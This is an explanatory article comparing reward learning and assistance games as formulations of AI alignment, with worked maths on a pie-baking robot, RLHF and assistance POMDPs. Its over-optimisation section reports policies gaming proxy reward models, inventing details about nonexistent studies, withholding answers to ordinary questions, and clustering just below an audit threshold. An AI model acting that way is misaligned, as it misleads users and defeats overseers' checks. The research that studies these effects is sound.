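# Reward learning and assistance as formulations of AI alignment

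## What reward learning and assistance are

Reward learning and assistance are two ways to formulate a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. The problem is how to get a system to do what a person wants when nobody has written down exactly what that is. In reward learning, the system first uses human feedback to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores what happens. A separate process then acts to get the highest score. In assistance, a single decision rule learns about the person's goal and acts on it at the same time, and it treats the person as part of the situation when it plans.

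Both also start from the difficulty of writing goals by hand. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) borrows a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot scores highest by repeatedly dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, gave the general reason in an interview on the podcast TalkRL. He said that a reward function specifies the right behaviour in every possible circumstance, and no designer has thought through them all. People find it much easier to judge particular cases, so researchers began to have systems learn the goal from people. That leaves open what a system should do while its knowledge of the goal is still incomplete.

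### A pie for Alice

Shah's example is a household robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. Alice is at the office, where the robot can't reach her. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and the robot's guess would probably be wrong. But the crust is the same for all three. A sensible cook would make the crust now, ask Alice which filling she wants when she comes home, and then add it.

Researchers use the vocabulary of sequential decisions to say precisely what makes that plan sensible. A *state*, s, describes everything relevant at one moment, such as whether there is a crust on the counter, what is in the fridge, and whether Alice is home. An *action*, a, is something the robot can do, such as rolling dough or asking a question. A transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after an action. The *reward function*, R, assigns a number to what happens,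 and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. Together, these form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward.

An ordinary MDP solver is given R, but the robot is not. The robot knows how ovens work but not how Alice would value the results. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 paper, distinguished in an interview with Filan (2021) between objective information about how the world will unfold and normative information about how to value the possibilities. The formalism represents the missing normative information as one hidden quantity, the *reward parameters* θ, and writes the reward as R(s, a; θ). Θ is the set of values that θ could take. For the pie, Θ has three members, and R might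 be 1 if Alice gets the filling that θ specifies and 0 otherwise.

Three is an unrealistically small number of possible values, though most research has not used many more. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper that tries to scale assistance up, reports that a handful of earlier experiments used around ten or fewer, while its own environment has roughly 10^400. The contents of Θ matter as much as its size, because no evidence can lead the robot to conclude that Alice wants rhubarb if rhubarb isn't in the set.

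The robot's *belief*, b(θ), is its current probability distribution over Θ. It starts from a prior, perhaps one third on each filling, and the robot updates it after seeing what Alice does. The update depends on the *human model*, the assumed rule that connects Alice's behaviour to what she wants. This is written πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), the probability that she takes action aᴴ in state s if her reward parameters are θ. Suppose that, under the human model, Alice names the filling she wants 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, because she is tired or the robot mishears. If she says "cherry", the belief in cherry rises from one third to 0.9 by Bayes' rule. If she instead answers at random under the human model, the belief in cherry stays at one third.

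So interpreting the evidence requires a model of how people choose their actions. The earliest methods assumed that people act optimally. A popular weaker assumption, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace through two later lines of work, is that people are noisily expert. They pick each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they sometimes make mistakes but are more likely to choose good actions than bad ones.

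Because the robot can't see θ, its problem can be modelled as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. This is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden from the agent, which must act on its belief about the hidden part. Shah described to Chauhan how to model Alice's pie this way. The hidden part of the state is θ, and Alice's behaviour is part of the transition function, so what she does next depends on θ, much as a thermometer reading depends on temperature. The robot then faces one planning problem in which flour, ovens and Alice are all parts of the environment.

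### Two modules or one policy

With these symbols, we can state each formulation in a line or two. From here on, "assistant" means the AI system in either formulation.

In reward learning, a first module turns feedback into a belief (or a single best estimate), and a second module takes that result as fixed and maximises it:

$$b(\theta) = P(\theta \mid \text{feedback}), \qquad \text{then} \qquad \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t; \theta)\Big]$$

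In assistance there is one maximisation. It starts from the prior b₀, and the policy may respond to everything the assistant has seen so far, including what the person has done:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b_0,\; a^H_t \sim \pi^H(\cdot \mid s_t, \theta)}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a_t; \theta)\Big]$$

The important difference between the two expressions is where the person appears. In the first, Alice has done her part before the maximisation begins. In the second, the expectation includes her future actions, so a plan can score higher because of things she hasn't said yet. The crust-first plan scores well because the assistant can predict that Alice will come home and answer a question, and that her answer will be useful. Asking her is one more action, which takes time but improves later decisions, so nobody has to instruct the assistant separately to be curious.

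In the same kitchen, if a reward-learning assistant's first module waits for Alice before settling on a belief, the second module has nothing to work from, and no crust gets made all afternoon. If the first module passes on its uncertain belief, the second bakes one of three equally likely fillings and is wrong two times in three. Shah's diagnosis is that the second module can't ask questions, so it can't even represent the plan a person would follow.

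Reward learning differs from assistance in how it chooses questions. Its first module can pick its own questions, but it can't pick them based on what the assistant is about to do. Shah gives the comic example of a new household robot that asks when you like dinner, then what colour you would paint your house, then where you would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. Every answer is informative about θ, but an assistance policy would not ask about aliens until a landing looked likely. Both formulations can handle uncertainty about the goal. A reward-learning system can carry a full distribution over θ into its second stage and maximise the average reward, or guard against the worst case. Shah notes that many deep-learning versions drop the uncertainty, but the formulation doesn't force them to.

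### How a system is trained and how it reasons

The best-known descendant of reward learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a *reward model*, usually a neural network, to human judgements and then train a policy to score well on it. Shah resists comparing RLHF with assistance to decide which is better, and I think his reason is the most useful part of the interview.

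He distinguishes how people train an AI system from what the system does after training. Learning from human feedback (demonstrations, comparisons between two videos, corrections) is a family of training methods. Reward learning and assistance, as his work uses the terms, describe the trained system. Human feedback can train a system that acts as though it were an assistance policy or one that acts as though it had two modules.

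In the pie example, suppose raters watch recordings of many robots baking for many different customers, and prefer the recordings in which the robot makes the crust, waits and asks. Developers fit a reward model to those preferences and train a policy on it. This is reward learning, because the training procedure estimates a reward and then maximises it. The resulting policy makes the crust, waits for Alice and asks. If the raters had preferred robots that never bother anyone, the same procedure would have produced a policy that commits to a guess.

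The reward model represents what the raters approve of across all customers, something like "give people the pie they want". This is easy to confuse with what one customer, Alice, wants tonight, which is a separate unknown. Even if the reward model is frozen before deployment, the policy may still have to find out in the kitchen what Alice wants.

Not everyone uses the terms as Shah does. *AssistanceZero* presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF for *training* assistants, and that comparison is fair because both are training methods. But even if one method proved better, you would still have to examine a given RLHF-trained system to learn how it handles its uncertainty about a user.

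It is hard to tell whether a trained network has a belief over θ, because training constrains only its outputs in the situations it was trained on, and many different internal computations could produce those outputs. A network that asks about fillings may be tracking something like a belief over θ, or it may have learned that a question usually comes between crust and filling. Both would behave the same way in the usual kitchen situation, but if Alice left a note saying "cherry, please", only the second would still ask. Shah's phrase "acts as though" is therefore appropriately cautious.

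### Where the two formulations came from

The older ancestor is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, the reverse of planning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out an obvious flaw and a subtler one in using IRL to build helpful machines. A robot that watches you make coffee every morning and adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself. You can fix that by telling the robot to maximise *your* reward. The subtler flaw is that IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who wants to teach a robot to make coffee will explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are, not just make a cup efficiently.

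Work on assistance began separately. In 2007, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, described an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the goal of the person being helped. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) called a closely related class of problems hidden-goal MDPs, and Fern and colleagues developed these at length in a 2014 journal paper. All of this work treats the person as part of the environment, with a known policy that the assistant models and plans around. The 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) made the person a second player. The person and the assistant share one reward function, only the person sees θ at the start, and both choose policies. The person now has a reason to teach the assistant, because a better-informed assistant gets her more reward. If the person's policy is fixed in advance, the game becomes the kind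 of single-agent problem Fern's group had studied, in which the assistant looks for its *best response*, the policy with the highest expected reward given the person's policy.

Researchers have never quite agreed on the names. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that CIRL is the simplest base case of a broader class, *assistance games*. Other papers, including *AssistanceZero*, use CIRL as an earlier name for assistance games, and this looser usage does little harm.

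Reward learning, meanwhile, moved to neural networks. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) learned a reward function from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) then made it a general research direction to learn the reward from interaction with the user and optimise it with reinforcement learning. By the end of 2020, reward learning and assistance had separate literatures, with overlapping authors and no agreed account of how the two related. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) named the contrast and argued for assistance. Shah told Chauhan that the models came from Fern's group and from the CIRL paper, and that the new paper was meant to explain why they were so nice.

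Assistance remains the smaller field, but it is active. In 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues published *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which gives what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the two players repeat many times.

The case for assistance leaves three questions. The first is whether assistance contains reward learning, so that anyone doing reward learning is already doing a restricted version of assistance. Shah and his co-authors say it does, under conditions that need spelling out. The second is what disadvantages the extra generality brings. Shah concedes that exact belief updating over a large Θ is computationally intractable, and a policy that plans around a person also has more ways to go wrong if its model of that person is wrong. The third is whether the two can be combined, using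 a learned reward for part of the task in a system that keeps asking Alice what she wants.

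## How reward learning estimates a goal and then pursues it

In reward learning, developers collect feedback, assume a model of how people give it, fit a reward function, and optimise a policy against that function. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, where a *prompt* x replaces the state and a complete response y replaces the action.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The commonest kind of feedback is a comparison. A rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. To turn picks into numbers, developers usually assume a human model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r is the reward, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

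$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The probability that the rater prefers one response over the other depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either response. A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of preferring the better response, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. This is the same model as the noisily expert person, applied to a choice between two options.

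The reward model r_φ, with adjustable weights φ, reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard loss for fitting it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 + e^{\,r_\varphi(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r_\varphi(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\big)\Big]$$

If the network scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, that pair adds 0.13 to the loss. A tie adds 0.69, and scoring the chosen response 2 points below the rejected one adds 2.13. Raters don't have to assign numerical scores, because the loss uses only their choices. Training adjusts φ to lower the average loss, which amounts to making those choices as probable as possible under the human model.

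### Optimising a policy against the learned reward

RLHF then searches for a policy that scores well without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\varphi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π₀ is the starting policy, typically a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example conversations. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has drifted from π₀. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under π₀. The coefficient β sets how much reward to subtract per unit of divergence. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model learned from a limited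 set of responses, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy's responses move away from that set.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the training loop. The policy samples responses, the reward model scores them, a frozen reference model supplies the KL penalty, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy. The loop then repeats with the updated policy.

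This objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each response is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r_φ(x, y)/β). At β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so with a weak penalty a small scoring error can determine what the policy does. Actual training may stop short of the exact solution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, edited reward models partway through training and found that the resulting change in the policy levelled off at about half the size the formula implies.

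*Best-of-n* sampling is an optimiser that uses less compute and does no training. It draws n responses from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest score.

### Many kinds of feedback, one θ

Comparisons are only one way in which people reveal what they want. Alice might bake a pie herself while the robot watches, push its arm away from the blueberries, or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as the same kind of evidence. In each case the person picks an option c from a set of options C, and a *grounding function* ψ translates each option into robot behaviour that the reward function can score. The human model is then

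$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(k \cdot r(\psi(c);\theta)\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(k \cdot r(\psi(c');\theta)\big)}$$

where k says how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, k = 1 and behaviours that ground to themselves, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. In a demonstration, C is every course of action the person could have shown. For a push on the arm, C is every push she could have given, and ψ maps each push to a smoothly bent version of the robot's planned motion.

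The method can learn even from a sparse signal such as the off switch. Suppose the robot is reaching for the blueberries and Alice turns it off. Her options were to press the button or do nothing. Pressing it grounds to "whatever the robot had done so far, then standing still", and doing nothing grounds to the finished blueberry pie. With the earlier reward of 1 for the right filling and 0 otherwise, and k = 1, Alice presses the button with probability 27% if she wants blueberry. If she wants apple or cherry, neither outcome gives her a pie she likes, so she presses it half the time. The robot therefore uses Bayes' rule to lower its belief in blueberry from 33% to 21%. With k = 5, the same button press lowers it to less than 1%.

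If the pieces of evidence are independent given θ, the robot can multiply their probabilities, so a demonstration in the morning and a shutdown in the evening update the same belief. Jeon and colleagues also treat the choice of feedback type as evidence, such as Alice reaching for the switch when she could have said "not blueberry". But nobody observes which options she was considering, and if the developer guesses them wrongly, the human model is wrong.

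### Keeping a distribution and choosing questions

When a neural network represents the reward function, updating a full distribution over its weights is often intractable, so deep-learning systems usually keep only a point estimate, the weights φ that best fit the data.

A point estimate discards information about how strong the evidence was. Suppose one rater once preferred a cherry pie to a blueberry pie. A distribution would still give some probability to blueberry being better, since raters make mistakes. With a point estimate, the loss for that comparison keeps falling as cherry's score rises further above blueberry's, and if the network can score the two pies freely, nothing in the loss limits the gap. The usual precaution is to train for only one pass over the data. Malik and colleagues found this rule too strict, since eight of the eighteen best reward models in one of their comparisons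 had trained for two passes.

A learner with a distribution can also work out which question to ask next. The usual criterion is expected *information gain*. For question i and belief b, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim b,\; c \sim P_i(\cdot \mid \theta)}\left[\log \frac{P_i(c \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\, P_i(c \mid \theta')}\right]$$

The fraction compares an answer's probability given what the person wants with the probability the robot gave it before she answered. In the pie example, the robot starts with three equally likely fillings, which is 1.58 bits of uncertainty (one bit is the information in a fair coin flip). If Alice's answers are 90% reliable, as before, asking "which filling?" gains about 1.02 bits and asking "is it apple?" gains about 0.48. Asking whether she likes pie gains nothing if she would say yes under all three values of θ.

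A designer can subtract a penalty for the person's time from the gain. In Jeon and colleagues' test environments, this kind of selection favoured demonstrations early on, when the learner had little information, and comparisons later for fine-tuning.

### What feedback cannot determine

Even with a correct model of the human and unlimited data, reward learning may only narrow the reward function down to a set of candidates. The reward is then called *partially identifiable*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises which candidates remain for several kinds of feedback.

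The simplest ambiguity is the scale of the reward. If raters never make mistakes, their choices show only which option is better, and multiplying every reward by ten changes no choice. Noisy raters reveal more. If Bradley–Terry is exactly right, their error rate measures the size of the gap in reward between two options, with a 73% preference meaning a gap of 1 and an 88% preference a gap of 2. This depends heavily on the precise form of the noise, which is a strong assumption to make about real people.

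The scale of the rewards doesn't affect the best policy when reward is the only term in the objective. It does matter in RLHF, where reward trades off against drift, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, the weight on the drift penalty. When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking alone may not be enough. If the robot knows only that Alice prefers cherry to apple and apple to blueberry, it can't tell whether to make her an apple pie or take a gamble between cherry and blueberry.

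*Potential shaping* is a less obvious ambiguity. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and zero to terminal states, and replace R with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Say Φ is 5 when there is a crust on the counter and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Making the crust now earns a bonus of 4.5. Turning the crust into a finished pie at the next step brings a penalty of 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the total is unchanged. The bonuses and penalties still cancel if the robot waits an hour with the crust on the counter. From a given starting state, shaping shifts the value of every plan by the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Neither demonstrations from a noisily rational expert nor comparisons of complete courses of action that begin in the same state can distinguish R from R′. This hardly matters for finding a good policy, but it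 matters to anyone who reads the learned reward to find out what Alice values, because she might appear to value raw crust for itself.

A more serious problem arises when developers learn the reward in one environment and use it in another. Suppose an unreliable oven's high setting produces golden and burnt pies equally often. Watching an expert choose between settings reveals only the average value of choosing "high". A reward of 1 for golden and 0 for burnt fits the data, but so does the reverse, because both average one half. If a better oven then gives golden pies 90% of the time, the true value of "high" rises to 0.9, while the reversed reward gives it a value of 0.1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment behaves differently, a reward consistent with all the old data can assign any values to the available actions. Their theorem applies when rewards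 depend on the resulting state and feedback depends only on the expected value of actions, as demonstrations do. Asking raters to compare golden pies with burnt ones would show which reward is correct in this example, but such comparisons would still not determine the reward for events that could never happen in training.

### Over-optimisation

With finite data, the fitted reward is also wrong in places, and an optimiser finds those places. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, fitted smaller proxy reward models to most of those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and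 later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score R followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where the constants a and b depend on the optimiser and the reward model. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training earlier.

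If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on the proxy would still raise the gold score, though more slowly than selecting on the gold score itself. The observed decline in the gold score means that some of the proxy's errors are more harmful than such noise. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same type of curve fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality.

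Newer work connects the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards the achievable gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the permitted KL divergence, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit, so the drift allowance should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by just 40%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward for the smallest proxy, against 57.1% for growth proportional to M. Plain log M reached 99.0%, so that particular curve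 hardly separates the two. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human labels for later.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with the usual KL penalty. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. Early progress was mostly real. In one run, the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score levelled off rather than collapsing. They attribute this to the penalty, and the gold score fell further in a run with a looser one. Gao and colleagues had set the penalty to zero in most of their experiments, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

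A flat average can still hide bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked their trained policies about studies, laws and novels that don't exist. One reward model gave higher scores to confident specifics, and policies trained against it invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before RLHF. Another gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Policies trained against it fabricated much less, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead. Both reward models had about the same accuracy on held-out comparisons.

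Proposed remedies include combining several reward models, penalising uncertain scores and correcting for length. Wang and colleagues tried auditing responses at random during training. An audit replaces a response's proxy score with its gold score and subtracts a penalty if the proxy score was too high by more than a set tolerance. Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones when the expected penalty was the same. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% increased the policy's win rate, as judged by independent models, by about 4 percentage points. Audits targeted at suspicious responses did no better per audit than random ones, and a small cluster of responses formed just below the threshold for triggering a targeted audit.

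All of these experiments use a model in place of people, which makes repeated measurement affordable, but they do not show how closely the curves match human judgement.

### The practical case for separate stages

Developers have practical reasons to fix the estimate of the goal, even though pursuing a fixed estimate leads to over-optimisation. Recent evidence supports some of these reasons more strongly than others.

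Most obviously, the separation lets developers use people occasionally instead of throughout training. A training run by Wang and colleagues scored 8 responses to each of 64 prompts at each of 600 steps, or 307,200 responses in total. At a minute each, a person would need more than 5,000 hours to score them. One of the reward models in those runs needed only 3,000 comparisons. A single round of data collection may not be enough, though. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slowed over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round. Audits also use the expensive judge during optimisation.

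Separating the two stages also lets developers test a reward model before optimising against it. RewardBench 2, built by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, mathematics, safety and other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling, which makes it useful to developers who plan to use best-of-n.

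The same score was a much weaker predictor of results from reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones, provided they matched the policy's origins and training prompts. Best-of-n only chooses among responses that the starting policy already produces, whereas PPO changes the responses, so a fixed test set covers less and less of what the reward model must score as training continues.

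In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. They trained language models to judge pairs of stories, some by reasoning first and some by answering immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every model size. But when the judges supplied preferences for training story-writing policies, the immediate-answer judges produced the better peak policy in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. However, the gold evaluator that scored the policies was also an immediate-answer model from the same family, and may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. A different judge preferred the immediate-answer policies' stories in only 42 of 80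 comparisons, too small a margin to show which policies were better.

Better tests may recover some of the lost predictive power. *R-Align* (2026) confirms that accuracy on verdicts alone only weakly predicts RLHF results, and reports a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark for a score that also takes the judge's stated reasons into account. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims to track both best-of-n and PPO results more closely than other benchmarks do.

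Before optimising against a reward model, developers can also test it on the policy they will train. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from a partly trained policy and scored them with the reward model before and after an edit. They calculated how strongly each feature of a response, such as its length or number of headers, varied with the change in score. This forecast correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it was consistent across starting policies. It also ranked the edits almost perfectly by how much they would widen the gap between proxy and gold scores over the first 30 training steps. By step 200, the ranking had reversed for edits the researchers had planted, though it held for genuine upgrades of the reward model. Developers therefore need to repeat the test as the policy changes.

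The remaining advantage is reuse, since a fitted reward model is a separate object that can rank samples and later train a policy. Reusing it with a different policy is riskier. In PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, performance fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model had trained on different prompts. They recommend using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train a new one for your own policy. The rent-seeking experiments suggest that a mismatch isn't always harmful, since policies exploited reward models from their own model family no more and no less than those from other families. All the reward models had trained on the same pool of responses, which came from every family, so the coverage of the comparisons may matter more than which family the reward model belongs to.

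## How an assistant learns the goal while it helps

In reward learning, developers finish a reward model before they train a policy against it. In assistance, nobody estimates θ in advance. When Alice's robot starts on the crust, it has only a prior over fillings and must learn which one Alice wants while working beside her. The assistance game formally describes this situation, with Alice and the robot as two players who share a goal.

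### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build the game by extending a Markov decision process. The game has a set of states S and two action sets, 𝒜ᴴ for the person and 𝒜 for the assistant. The transition function T(s′ | s, aᴴ, a) and the reward R(s, aᴴ, a; θ) both depend on the two players' actions. P₀(s₀, θ) is a prior over the starting state and the reward parameters, and γ discounts later rewards as before.

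Before play begins, chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from P₀. Alice sees both. The assistant sees the state but not θ, though it knows P₀ and therefore how likely each value was. At each step the two players choose their actions, see what the other did, and move to the next state. θ stays the same throughout. Both players try to maximise one quantity, the joint expected return:

$$J(\pi^H, \pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a_t; \theta)\Big]$$

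This expression uses Alice's true θ, so her actual goal determines the assistant's score. But the assistant's policy π takes only the history of states and actions as input. The assistant observes neither θ nor the reward, because it could infer θ if it saw its reward after each pie.

The designer can optimise a score that the assistant never sees because the optimisation takes place in a model, where the designer can average the score over every θ in the prior. In training, *AssistanceZero* draws a goal at the start of each practice episode, gives it to a simulated person and hides it from the assistant, then scores the result by that goal. In Alice's kitchen, nobody computes a score, and the assistant follows the policy that did best on average.

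A policy trained on raters' approval can get more reward by making a bad pie look good. In the assistance game, the assistant is scored by the true θ, which is about the pie and not Alice's verdict on it, so a pie that only fools her gets no reward. *AssistanceZero* therefore claims that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive. This is true inside the model, but it depends on the designer having modelled Alice and her possible goals correctly.

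Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee who has desires of her own. In their model, the assistant has no competing desires, so any misalignment comes from its not knowing θ.

The definition leaves θ and the actions general. For a coding assistant, θ could be the set of tests the finished program should pass. Alice's actions could include speaking, cooking or pressing an off switch, and each can be evidence about θ.

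### Treating Alice as part of the environment

If Alice follows a fixed policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) and θ is in the hidden part of the state, as in Shah's version of the pie, the game has only one decision-maker left. The probability of what happens next is

$$P(s', \theta', a^H \mid s, \theta, a) = \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a)\; \mathbf{1}[\theta' = \theta]$$

The first factor describes Alice's choice, the second describes how the kitchen changes, and the last keeps her goal constant. The assistant observes s′ and aᴴ. *AssistanceZero* calls this POMDP an assistance POMDP and credits Shah and colleagues with proving that solving it gives the assistant's best response to πᴴ.

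A solution to a POMDP is a conditional plan, which contains a response to each thing the agent might learn. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a cooking game in which a person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. The robot first prepares meat. If the person then adds bread, the robot prepares a second slice, and if she adds tomatoes, it prepares more tomatoes. If she also prepares meat, it does nothing.

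The robot's belief tells it which branch of the plan to follow. After Alice acts, Bayes' rule gives

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

The transition function T no longer appears because ovens and fridges behave the same way whatever Alice wants. Once the robot has seen her action, the next state gives it no more information about θ.

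Suppose the robot knows from past orders that Alice wants apple pie with probability 0.5, blueberry with probability 0.3 and cherry with probability 0.2. She comes home and fetches apples from the cellar. Under the human model, she does this with probability 0.8 if she wants apple pie and 0.1 otherwise, since people also eat apples without baking them.

| Filling | Prior | Probability of fetching apples | Product | Posterior |
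|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Blueberry | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Cherry | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.45, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. The robot is now fairly confident, even though Alice has told it nothing. It would also have learned something if she had left the apples where they were. The probability of apple would have fallen to 0.18, and blueberry would have become the most likely option at 0.49.

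### When a question is worth asking

J does not reward the assistant for knowing θ, so it should ask a question only if it expects the answer to improve its later actions enough to raise J by more than asking lowers it.

In the pie example, the right filling again earns a reward of 1 and answers are 90% reliable. Before Alice fetches anything, the robot's best guess is apple, which is right half the time. If the robot asks and then bakes the most probable filling, it is right 90% of the time, so asking raises its expected reward by 0.40.

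After Alice has fetched the apples, the robot guesses correctly 88.9% of the time without asking and 90.4% of the time if it asks, so the question is now worth less than 0.02. If she answered "cherry", baking apple would still be slightly better, because she is now more likely to have misspoken than to want cherry. If interrupting Alice carries a penalty of 0.05, the robot should ask her before she goes to the cellar but not after.

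The second question rates much higher under the information-gain criterion from reward learning than its value for the pie would suggest. Asking yields 0.94 bits before the apples and 0.33 bits after, a drop of about two thirds, while its value for the pie drops by a factor of more than 25. The two measures differ because most of the remaining information would not change what the robot does.

The same calculation applies when the assistant learns without asking a question, such as by making the crust and watching what Alice takes out of the fridge. How much reward an assistant must lose while it is still uncertain depends on the problem. For some problems with hidden goals, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* gives a policy whose worst-case loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible goals, so squaring that number only doubles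 the bound on the loss.

### Best responses, optimal pairs and conventions

So far the assistant has looked for its best response to a fixed policy for Alice. If the designer assumes that Alice acts as an expert working alone would, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the part of that response that turns her behaviour into a belief about her goal.

But Alice's behaviour may depend on what the robot believes and how it plans to act on that belief. For example, if she can see that it is about to reach for the blueberries, she may hold up an apple. Malik and colleagues point out that a designer can then no longer model her as part of the environment in advance, because the environment would change with the robot's plan.

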